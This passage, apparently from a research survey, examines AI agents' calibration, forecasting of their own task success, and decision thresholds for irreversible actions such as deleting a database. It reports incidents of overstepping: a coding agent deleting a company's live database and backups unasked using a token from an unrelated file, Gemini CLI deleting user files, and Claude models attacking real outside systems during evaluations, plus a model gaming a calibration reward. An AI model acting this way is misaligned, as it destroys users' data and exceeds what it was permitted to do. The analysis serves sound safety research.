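The experiment probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model picked only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, so the list overrepresents those it rated too high and underrepresents those it rated too low. But this selection can hardly account for a gap of 51 points. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction of the problem for a nearly finished proof. On the conjecture it rated at 90%, it reduced the problem to some inequalities that it couldn't prove.

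### Calibrated beliefs can still be unjustified

Suppose a shop has 100 databases and 80 of them are test copies. An agent that gives each database an 80% chance of being a test copy is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the agent's context already contains logs showing live customer orders in the other 20, and the agent ignores them. Its calibration doesn't change, since 80 of the 100 are still copies, but its confidence that those 20 are copies is unjustified on almost any account of justification. Calibration is a property of a whole set of beliefs, so you can't tell from the score alone whether any one belief is well supported.

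The score also depends on which beliefs are included. Suppose an agent claims 100 times, with 90% confidence, that a database is safe to delete, and is right 90 times. Eighty of the claims came from practice environments, and 78 of those were right. The other 20 concerned the shop's own servers, and only 12 of those were right. The agent is calibrated overall, but it is underconfident in practice environments and badly overconfident on the shop's servers, where mistakes do more harm. This is the generality problem raised against Goldman's account of justification. Reporting results for smaller classes helps, but leaves fewer cases in each class, which brings back the error from small samples.

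A good result may not carry over to new conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested agents whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 on SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), 0.45 on GPQA and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam. An engineer who had seen only the SimpleQA result would have trusted those agents far too much on Humanity's Last Exam.

The Claude incidents illustrate how good average calibration can hide serious errors. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had attacked real outside systems. If the search missed few cases, a hypothetical model that said in every run, with 99.9% confidence, that its targets belonged to the exercise would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On average it would have been slightly underconfident, if anything, but it would have been almost certain and wrong in all six runs where real systems were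 harmed.

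## How well agents judge their own success on long tasks

Suppose the shop recovers its order records, and the engineer asks the agent to move them from orders_2 to a new server. The job takes twenty steps, such as copying the tables, checking the copies and pointing the website at the new address. The engineer wants to know how likely the whole job is to succeed, but she can't read that directly from the agent's confidence in each step.

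### From single steps to a whole task

If each step has a 98% chance of success, the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the job, then the chance that all twenty succeed is:

0.98^20 = 67%

If an agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others, it has a 36% chance of finishing a fifty-step task and a 13% chance of finishing a hundred-step one. To have a 90% chance of finishing twenty steps, it would need to succeed at each one about 99.5% of the time.

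Steps are rarely independent, though, and Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying their probabilities can then give an estimate that is too high or too low. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated. The pair succeeds half the time if both steps succeed only on heads, and never if one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, but multiplying gives 25% in both cases. For twenty steps at 98%, the true chance of success could be as low as 60%, if no run has more than one failure, or as high as 98%, if the steps all fail in the same runs.

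Lin and colleagues also measured how steps depend on each other. In ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, errors clustered in the same runs for both models tested, so more runs stayed free of errors than the product of the per-step success probabilities implied. In chains of questions, they found dependence between steps in only one of four conditions, and it was weak. Since clustering makes the product too low, an agent whose multiplied confidences are too high is probably overconfident about the individual steps.

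An agent can sometimes recover from a failed step, for example by rerunning a copy command. There may also be several ways to reach the goal, so it can be unclear whether a given step was right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore has the agent report, at each step, the probability that the whole task will succeed given everything that has happened so far.

Agents don't retry some failed steps because nothing reveals the error. Suppose that at step 3 the agent connects to an outdated replica of orders_2 and counts 40,000 orders, when the live database has 41,000. At step 12 it counts 40,000 orders on the new server and concludes that the copy is complete. This check relies on the earlier count, so it can't detect that the count was wrong. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, argues that a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading tool result, which then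 makes the agent more certain at the next step. Mao argues for this effect rather than measuring it, but the replica example shows how it could happen.

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating or using it, and the stage of the agent's work. They distinguish five sources, which call for different responses:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Possible response |
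|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The engineer didn't say whether to move cancelled orders | Ask her |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know which date format the new server uses | Look it up |
| Tools and surroundings | A query times out and returns only some of the rows | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent connected to the wrong replica nine steps ago | Go back and redo the later steps |
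| Other agents | A second agent confirms the copy after reading only the first agent's notes | Find out what the confirmation is based on |

If the agent reports only that it is 70% sure, the engineer can't tell which of these responses it needs.

### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) measured how well coding agents forecast success on whole tasks. It reported results for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changing an average of about 107 lines across four files. Tests decided whether each set of changes worked. For each coding agent, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, so the estimates are a model's forecasts for another copy of itself, not reports by the agent that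 did the work.

The estimating agents saw the task and the patch after the work was finished. On average, they estimated the chance of success at 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, but the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%, respectively. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the success rate, and how well the estimates separated successes from failures (measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

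| Model | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35 points, AUROC 0.62 | +39 points, AUROC 0.58 | +26 points, AUROC 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77 points, AUROC 0.53 | +55 points, AUROC 0.51 | +40 points, AUROC 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37 points, AUROC 0.64 | +34 points, AUROC 0.55 | +20 points, AUROC 0.64 |

For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, but the differences could be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. One would expect a finished patch to help a lot, but there is no sign that it did.

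Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, while an agent that hasn't seen one has to think about what makes the task difficult. On a task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent that hadn't seen a patch gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, getting a setting's exact name right without outside documentation. The agent that saw the patch judged the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Any patch for this task has to name the setting, and a wrong name can look as good to a reader as the right one.

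The estimating agents could not run the code, because that might have revealed the test results. The experiment therefore shows how well models judge a patch by reading it. An agent that can run its own tests has better evidence, as long as the tests check what the task requires.

The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. The average fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop alone is not good evidence that an agent had noticed trouble. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Stopping Claude's runs whenever the estimate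 dropped sharply would have ended many that were going to succeed.

Asking the reviewer to find bugs, rather than to judge whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence for all three models. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, while bug-hunting reviewers gave 45% of them that high a chance. One failed patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that the change matched the neighbouring code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later function would leave the new field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Ordinary reviewers mostly noted good features and rarely tried to prove the patch wrong, the same habit that kept models from finding the hidden rule in the falsification experiment.

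Part of the improvement may come only from lowering estimates overall, which helps any forecaster who is too optimistic. Searching for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for failed ones, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. A statistical correction of GPT's ordinary reviews gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered estimates more for failed patches (18 and 16 points) than for working ones (5 and 8). That suggests the reviewers found real faults, although with 100 tasks these differences could also be due to chance. The search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

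Asking several models wasn't a good substitute. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT did solve more of the tasks, so some of that preference was deserved.

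### Which tools make agents overconfident

A tool can raise an agent's confidence without making its answer right. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of web search and a code interpreter on the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered questions in three set-ups: without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it had been trained to use through reinforcement learning. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, the researchers measured confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

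| Questions | Tool | Confidence without tool | With prompted tool use | With trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which alerts the model to the problem. A search nearly always returns some text, which usually shares words with the question, so the model may mistake it for support. The model may also become more confident because it searched, whatever the search returned.

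The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because search was paired with general knowledge and code with mathematics. On the mathematics questions, the model was already 97% confident in its wrong answers without tools, so its confidence had little room to rise. After training with the code interpreter, it was still almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

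Xuan and colleagues expect database queries to work like code, since a malformed query returns an error. But a well-formed query to an outdated replica returns an answer from the wrong database with no error message, so it is no better than a web search at helping the agent catch that mistake.

They also trained search agents to report honest confidence, starting with Damani and colleagues' reward for correctness and confidence. Under that reward, any answer given with 0% confidence scores zero, whether it is right or wrong. The small model apparently learned to exploit this. Its ECE on Natural Questions was only 0.09, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 43% for the same model trained only to be correct. Honest answers should still have scored higher on average, but training doesn't always find the best strategy.

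The paper's own reward gives every correct answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero, then adjusts both for confidence. A model trained with this reward reached 45.5% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30, down from 0.53 for training on correctness alone. Its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how today's best agents respond to tools.

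### Reading confidence from the whole run

One can look for signs of trouble in the record of an agent's run instead of asking the agent how sure it is. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, converts the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens at each step into 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the start and end, and how long the run and its steps are.

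A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then estimates whether the final answer is right. The researchers set the weights using runs labelled with their known outcomes. They chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and with 100 to 400 of them its errors were smaller and more consistent than those of neural networks. One version uses all 48 numbers, and a reduced version keeps only the most useful. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are now more than a year old.

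| Questions | Agent's stated confidence | Reduced version of the method |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE 0.12, AUROC 0.66 | ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.75 |
| GPQA | ECE 0.45, AUROC 0.59 | ECE 0.10, AUROC 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ECE 0.66, AUROC 0.61 | ECE 0.03, AUROC 0.64 |

The improvement on GPQA is more than a rescaling, because temperature scaling had left AUROC at 0.61 on those questions. The full record therefore contained information, missing from the last step, about which answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC hardly changed, and the very low ECE probably means the method learned how rarely agents succeed on that exam, which doesn't help much in identifying the right answers.

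The most useful single number usually described the first or last step. On GPQA, where the reasoning is long, nearly all the important numbers described one of those two steps. On SimpleQA, changes between steps and instability within steps mattered about as much as the first and last steps, perhaps because a simple search task can go wrong at several points.

Such a calibrator, trained on one task, also worked on similar tasks. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself. But on GPQA its ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a calibrator trained there. Another calibrator, trained on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.03 for direct training. Its AUROC was about 0.64, the same as with direct training, so it ranked the answers equally well. Only its estimate of how often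 agents succeed was wrong, and a modest number of labelled runs from the new task could correct that.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. It had a lower ECE (0.118) than a calibrator trained on GAIA itself (0.142), which they present as a step toward a universal reliability layer. However, its Brier score was 0.245, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. The calibrator trained on GAIA did better on both Brier score (0.233) and AUROC (0.69 against 0.65).

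### Long runs fail more often

The length of the run, one of the clues in that method, can predict failure without any information about confidence. A common way to score a run is to multiply the agent's confidences in its steps. If an agent is 95% confident at every step, a ten-step run scores 60% and a forty-step run scores 13%. If failed runs also tend to be longer, perhaps because an agent that can't finish keeps trying, this score will detect failures even when the confidences are meaningless.

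In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev tested this in June 2026 with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), and REAL (imitations of 11 real websites). Matsnev replaced each confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplied again over the same number of steps. Another score was one divided by the number of steps. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones, using the simplest of three ways of asking for confidence.

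| Benchmark | Real confidences multiplied | Random numbers multiplied | One divided by the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| WebShop | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| REAL | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

On ALFWorld, an AUROC of 0.91 would normally suggest that an agent knows very well when it is failing, but random numbers did just as well and counting the steps did better. On WebShop, the real confidences added a little information. On REAL, none of the scores was much better than chance, though with one of the other two ways of asking, the real confidences reached 0.66 and random numbers 0.52. (The paper's formula takes a root of the product that would mostly cancel the effect of length, but the reported calibration errors fit a plain product.)

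Using only the agent's confidence at its last step avoids multiplication. This confidence separated successes from failures well on ALFWorld (0.85) and WebShop (0.86) but not on REAL (0.42). The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues for finished patches. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since an agent still looking for a mug at the end of its run can tell that it hasn't finished, while a faulty patch can look complete. The confidences were still far too high as probabilities, with ECEs between 0.24 and 0.66.

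Asking agents for more self-assessment may also take effort away from the task. Across five models and five benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% when agents gave one confidence rating per step, and 27.0% when they also rated how clear the request was and saw all their earlier ratings. That difference could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success rate on the REAL benchmark fell from 32% to 19%.

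The length of a run is still useful. If most of the shop's successful migrations take twenty steps, the engineer should worry about one that has reached sixty. But that evidence comes from the step counter and doesn't show that the agent can recognise its own failures. Researchers can test for that ability by comparing runs at the same step, where every product has the same number of factors.

Lin and colleagues score confidence at separate checkpoints for four models with budgets of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all the checkpoints into one score also hid overconfidence late in the runs, because more runs reach the early checkpoints than the late ones. An engineer could therefore see a good overall calibration score for an agent that is badly overconfident when it is about to switch a website to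 a new server.

*Last Step Matters* (August 2026) reported that agents' early confidence was only weakly related to whether they eventually failed. Halfway through their runs, agents gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error was 0.46, equal to the gap between those averages, so agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level. They were better calibrated at the final step but still substantially overconfident.

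Newer models may still overestimate their own success. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved far fewer open conjectures than it had forecast, although those tasks were unusually hard and the model had picked ones it expected to solve.

Success on a single attempt also depends partly on luck. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a patch rated at 70% might have failed on an unlucky run of a task the agent usually solves. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) uses a design that can separate bad luck from bad forecasts. Small and frontier models estimate their chance of completing a terminal task from the instructions alone, five times per task. The researchers compare each model's average estimate with its success rate over repeated attempts at the same task.

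## When a belief is good enough to act on

An agent with accurate confidence still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Just before the deletion, the agent is 95% sure, on the engineer's word, that orders_2 is a test copy. That is plenty if she only wants a list of the shop's test databases, because somebody can correct a mistake in the list, but it is far too little for deleting the database.

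### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent is right, G the gain from acting if it is right, and L the loss from acting if it is wrong. Holding back counts as zero. On average, acting brings:

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting beats holding back. Equivalently, the agent should act only if the odds that it is right are better than L to G.

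Suppose deleting a test copy saves the shop $200 in storage, and deleting the live database costs it $200,000. The threshold is 200,000 ÷ 200,200 = 99.9%, or odds of 1,000 to 1. At 95%, the average result of deleting is:

0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $200,000 = −$9,810

The threshold depends on the consequences, so it can change while the evidence stays the same.

| Situation | Threshold | Deleting at 95% | Holding back |
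|---|---|---|---|
| The live data has no backup | 99.9% | −$9,810 | $0 |
| No backup, and a full disk will cost the shop $10,000 unless the agent frees space now | 94.9% | −$9,810 | −$10,000 |
| The live data has a backup, and restoring it costs $2,000 | 90.9% | +$90 | $0 |

In the second row, holding back also has a cost, which is subtracted from L in the numerator: (200,000 − 10,000) ÷ 200,200 = 94.9%. Deleting is then slightly less bad than holding back.

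The third row assumes the agent knows that a backup exists. If it is only 90% sure, the expected loss from a mistake is 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $200,000 = $21,800, and the threshold rises to 99.1%. An agent that is overconfident about the backup can therefore act when it shouldn't, even if its confidence about orders_2 is well calibrated.

The formula sets the threshold too low for a small shop that might not survive losing $200,000, because for that shop the loss is more than a thousand times as bad as a $200 gain is good. It also leaves out whether the engineer has the authority to order the deletion.

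### What a check is worth

The agent doesn't have to choose between deleting and holding back, because it can look inside first. Suppose a query costs $1 in computing and staff time and always shows correctly whether orders_2 is live. The agent deletes the database in the 95% of cases where it is a copy and leaves it alone otherwise:

0.95 × $200 − $1 = $189

So a $1 query turns an average loss of $9,810 into an average gain of $189.

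An agent that would otherwise hold back should pay up to p × G for a perfect check, which is $190 here. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves the same condition for agents deciding whether to rely on something they remember. If the agent is already above the threshold, the check is worth (1 − p) × L because it can prevent a mistake. At 99.95% confidence, that is still $100. A $1 check remains worthwhile until the agent is more than 99.9995% sure.

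Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a query is right 95% of the time, whether the database is a copy or live. The agent starts with odds of 19 to 1, and a result of "copy" multiplies them by 19, to 361 to 1. That is still short of 1,000 to 1, so the agent should hold back regardless of the result, and the query is worth nothing. But two such queries with independent errors can raise the odds to 6,859 to 1, and the pair is worth about $146. A single query that is right 99% of the time is worth about $88. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves that an imperfect check has no value when neither result would change the decision. In related work on monitoring agents, Lin and colleagues argue that whether stepping in now would change the outcome matters more than how likely a run is to fail.

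Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, a concept from the 1960s. *Value of Information* (2026) uses it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. The benefit of asking is the expected improvement in the agent's final action, and the drawbacks include annoying the user with too many questions. Asking the engineer "are you sure?" may be worth little here, because if she has mixed up two databases she will probably say yes, whereas the query doesn't depend on her memory.

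*Before Agents Decide* (2026) calls such steps epistemic actions, a term from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. In 1994 they distinguished epistemic actions, which reveal information or make it easier to use, from pragmatic actions, which advance the task directly. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its back doesn't move any piece relative to the others, but it lets the player choose a better move. An agent sees only what its tools return, so it often has to act to learn anything.

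*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that follows Bayes' rule, because the agent can always do what it would have done without it. The proof assumes that the agent updates correctly and then picks the best action, which language models don't reliably do.

### When the agent is too sure

The threshold applies to the agent's real chance of being right, but the agent has only its own estimate. Suppose it says that it is 99.95% sure. That is above the threshold, and by its own reckoning the deletion will gain $99.90 on average. If the agent is right only 97% of the time when it says this, the true average is:

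0.97 × $200 − 0.03 × $200,000 = −$5,806

An error of less than three percentage points has turned a sensible deletion into a very bad one, and the current agents described earlier are often wrong by much more. Testing wouldn't easily reveal such an error. To be 95% confident that an agent is right at least 99.9% of the time in some class of cases, one would need to see it handle about 3,000 of them without a mistake.

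The $1 check helps here too. An agent that is wrongly 99.95% sure should still value a perfect check at $100, so it should pay the $1. If it does, and accepts the result, the shop gains $193 on average instead of losing $5,806. Moderate overconfidence is therefore much less dangerous in an agent that checks before doing something irreversible. The check won't help if the agent explains away the result, as the Claude models did with signs that their targets were real.

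### A check that an agent didn't make

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command. Nine seconds later, the live data and the backups stored with it were gone. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and customers were arriving at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

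When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. The agent wrote this after the event, so it is weak evidence of what the agent believed when it sent the command. Crane published the command and the explanation, but not the full log. If the explanation is accurate, the agent risked the company's records to get past a credential problem and skipped a check that would have taken almost no effort.

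Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. It also recovered the data, on April 27 according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's token creation process didn't make the choice clear and made it easy to end up with more access than necessary.

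The recovery doesn't make the agent's decision better, because the agent had no evidence that Railway could recover the data. The new delay lowers L, which changes the calculation for future agents. But even with a low threshold, this agent wouldn't have had permission to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, made a similar mistake in July 2025. It permanently deleted a product manager's work after misinterpreting one failed command, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025).

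### What philosophers require of a belief

Using the threshold means treating a belief as a probability, without deciding whether the agent may believe outright that orders_2 is a copy. Philosophers have mostly asked instead what kind of belief gives someone the right to act.

In 1877, the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that it is seaworthy and knows he ought to pay for an inspection. Instead he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford judged him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had, and said he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

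An agent that finds a minute-old order in orders_2 and talks itself into believing that this is normal for a test copy is in the shipowner's position. An agent that has only the engineer's message has no doubts to suppress, so it isn't in that position. Clifford's rule, that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient, so the agent can't use it to decide whether her word is enough.

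Clifford thought the shipowner's belief was wrong as well as his action, because a man who is already convinced can't investigate fairly. He agreed that the owner had a duty to inspect the ship whatever he believed, but he didn't think the owner could believe what he liked as long as he had her inspected. The behaviour of the internal research model in the Claude incidents supports this view, since the model did investigate whether it was on the real internet but interpreted the results in favour of a simulation.

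In 2008, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley proposed a stricter condition. When a choice depends on whether something is true, they say, you may treat it as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. They support this with examples of how we criticize people. If a woman leads her friend down the wrong street on a hunch that a restaurant is there, the friend can complain that she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know. When the PocketOS agent said "I guessed", it was likewise admitting that it had acted without knowing.

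But we count as knowledge many things that aren't certain enough to justify deleting a database. If the engineer correctly tells a colleague that orders_2 is a copy, most people would say that the colleague now knows it. In an example from the philosopher Jessica Brown, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows which kidney is diseased, but she should still check the notes before removing it. Knowledge therefore isn't always enough to act on, and the agent should run the query even if it knows that orders_2 is a copy.

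Stanley answers that knowledge itself depends on the stakes, so the agent doesn't know that orders_2 is a copy once being wrong about it would cost $200,000. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar view about justification. In their 2002 example, a traveller overhears that a train will stop at Foxboro. If he doesn't much care whether it stops there, he is justified in believing that it will. If his career depends on reaching Foxboro in time, he needs to ask a railway employee, although his evidence is the same.

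Their argument also applies to the database. If the agent were justified in believing that orders_2 is a copy, it could reason that deleting a copy saves money and harms nobody, and then delete orders_2. It clearly shouldn't do that, so it isn't justified in the belief.

Many philosophers reply that the stakes change only what one should do. On their view, the engineer's message still justifies the belief just as well, and the mistake is to reason as if a justified belief could not be false. The agent can believe that orders_2 is a copy, remember that it might be wrong, and run the query. Feldman and Conee's evidentialism implies this reply, because it makes justification depend only on the evidence.

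The reply seems right for agents. If stakes affected justification, two agents with the same message would differ in what they were justified in believing because one had to delete the database and the other only had to list it. Stranger still, the full disk lowers the threshold to 94.9%, so an agent at 95% could regain its justification without learning anything new about orders_2. Fantl and McGrath's traveller has his own career to lose, but the agent loses nothing if the shop's orders disappear. The view therefore has to count the shop's losses, or an agent that cared less about the shop would be justified more easily.

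### Where the views recommend different actions

In the original case, where a $1 query is available, the agent should run it on nearly every view. The exception is the knowledge view combined with everyday standards for knowledge, which allows the agent to delete the database on the engineer's word alone if she is right. The agent can't tell from its own position whether she is right, so in practice it would act whenever it seemed to know, and lose $9,810 on average.

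The disagreement remains even with better evidence. Suppose the agent watched the backup job create orders_2 this morning, that such evidence is right 99.5% of the time, and that no further check is possible. By everyday standards, if orders_2 is a copy, the agent knows it is and may delete it. But deleting still loses $801 on average, so anyone who thinks the stakes matter, whether to the belief itself or only to the action, will say the agent shouldn't delete it.

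The full disk can reverse the positions. At 95% confidence, with $10,000 at stake if the agent waits and no time for a query, deleting has the lower expected loss. If the agent may act only on what it knows, and 95% confidence doesn't count as knowledge, it can't use "orders_2 is a copy" as its reason. It would hold back and lose slightly more on average, unless it may reason from something it does know, such as that there is a 95% chance of a copy. Clifford's rule forbids only believing on insufficient evidence, so under that rule the agent could delete the database as a gamble, as long as it didn't persuade itself that the gamble was safe.

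On either view, an agent should record in its notes how strong the evidence was, so that it can later compare that with the threshold for whatever it is about to do. If justification depends on stakes, the note "orders_2 is a test copy" can be justified when the agent is compiling a list but unjustified when the agent reads it before a deletion. If only the action depends on stakes, the note stays justified but isn't enough to decide whether to delete.

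### Good probabilities and bad decisions

An agent can know exactly how likely it is to be wrong and still act when it shouldn't. Suppose it checks 100 databases, is 95% sure that each one is a copy, and deletes them all. If 95 were copies, its calibration is perfect, but with the same gain and loss for each database, the shop is $981,000 worse off. Calibration tests don't show whether the agent compared its confidence with the right threshold, or with any threshold.

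Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, looked for this gap with questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The prompt asked the model to help a client by giving its best probabilistic call, searching the web, or saying that the outcome was unpredictable. Across 40 cases, the 12 models made a call 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. When the panel belonged to a different asset, they made a call 3.5% of the time.

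Those panels contained real data. A separate test on 24 cases also used a full panel in which every number was replaced with a figure from another date. Models made a call 24.5% of the time with a sparse panel, 37.6% with a full, real one, and 36.8% with the altered one, so the extra indicators had about the same effect whether or not they were true. An ideal Bayesian would ignore a panel with no information about the future, but these models acted on it. Three Claude models produced nearly all of the effect. Sonnet 5, for instance, went from 4.2% with the sparse panel to 62.5% with the full one. Four models never made a call, though one of them often gave unreadable answers, and another three nearly always made one.

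The models' stated probabilities hardly changed. In the 40-case test, they were on average 4.7 percentage points from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 points with the full panel. The result is less alarming than 54.0% suggests, because a model that said "52% likely to rise" counted as having made a call. If only calls at least 15 points from 50% count, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. The prompt also named no gain or loss, so there is no threshold for judging whether answering "52%" was a mistake.

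The paper's title also makes the probabilities sound better than they were. With the full panel, the Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 a model would get by always predicting 50%. When models gave a price a 55% to 65% chance of rising, it rose only 35% of the time. So the study shows that models' actions changed while their stated confidence stayed nearly the same, but it doesn't show models acting badly on good probabilities.

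Aggarwal also instructed the models to classify each question as predictable or not before deciding what to do. With the full panel, they classified the question as unpredictable 90% of the time, and the share of calls fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. This is the clearest evidence that the models could recognise an unpredictable question, but apparently they often didn't check for one unless the prompt told them to. The study is a single-author preprint, and its result about invented panels rests largely on one company's models.

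### Do models act on their stated confidence?

A test that states its penalties avoids the problem of the missing threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, depending on the prompt. If the penalty is λ points, the action threshold is λ ÷ (1 + λ), so it rises from 9% at the lowest penalty to 99% at the highest. The models hardly changed their behaviour. On very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they kept answering almost everything even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

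The researchers then decided for the models which answers to give, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence met the threshold. This improved the scores of all ten models on that exam. At penalties of 10 or more, with scores scaled for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. The models' stated confidence therefore contained information they weren't using to decide when to answer. But every score was still negative, so each model would have done better by never answering. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, about 50 points too high, and a threshold rule can't fully correct an error like that.

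Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, mainly from token probabilities, then asked the questions again with the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

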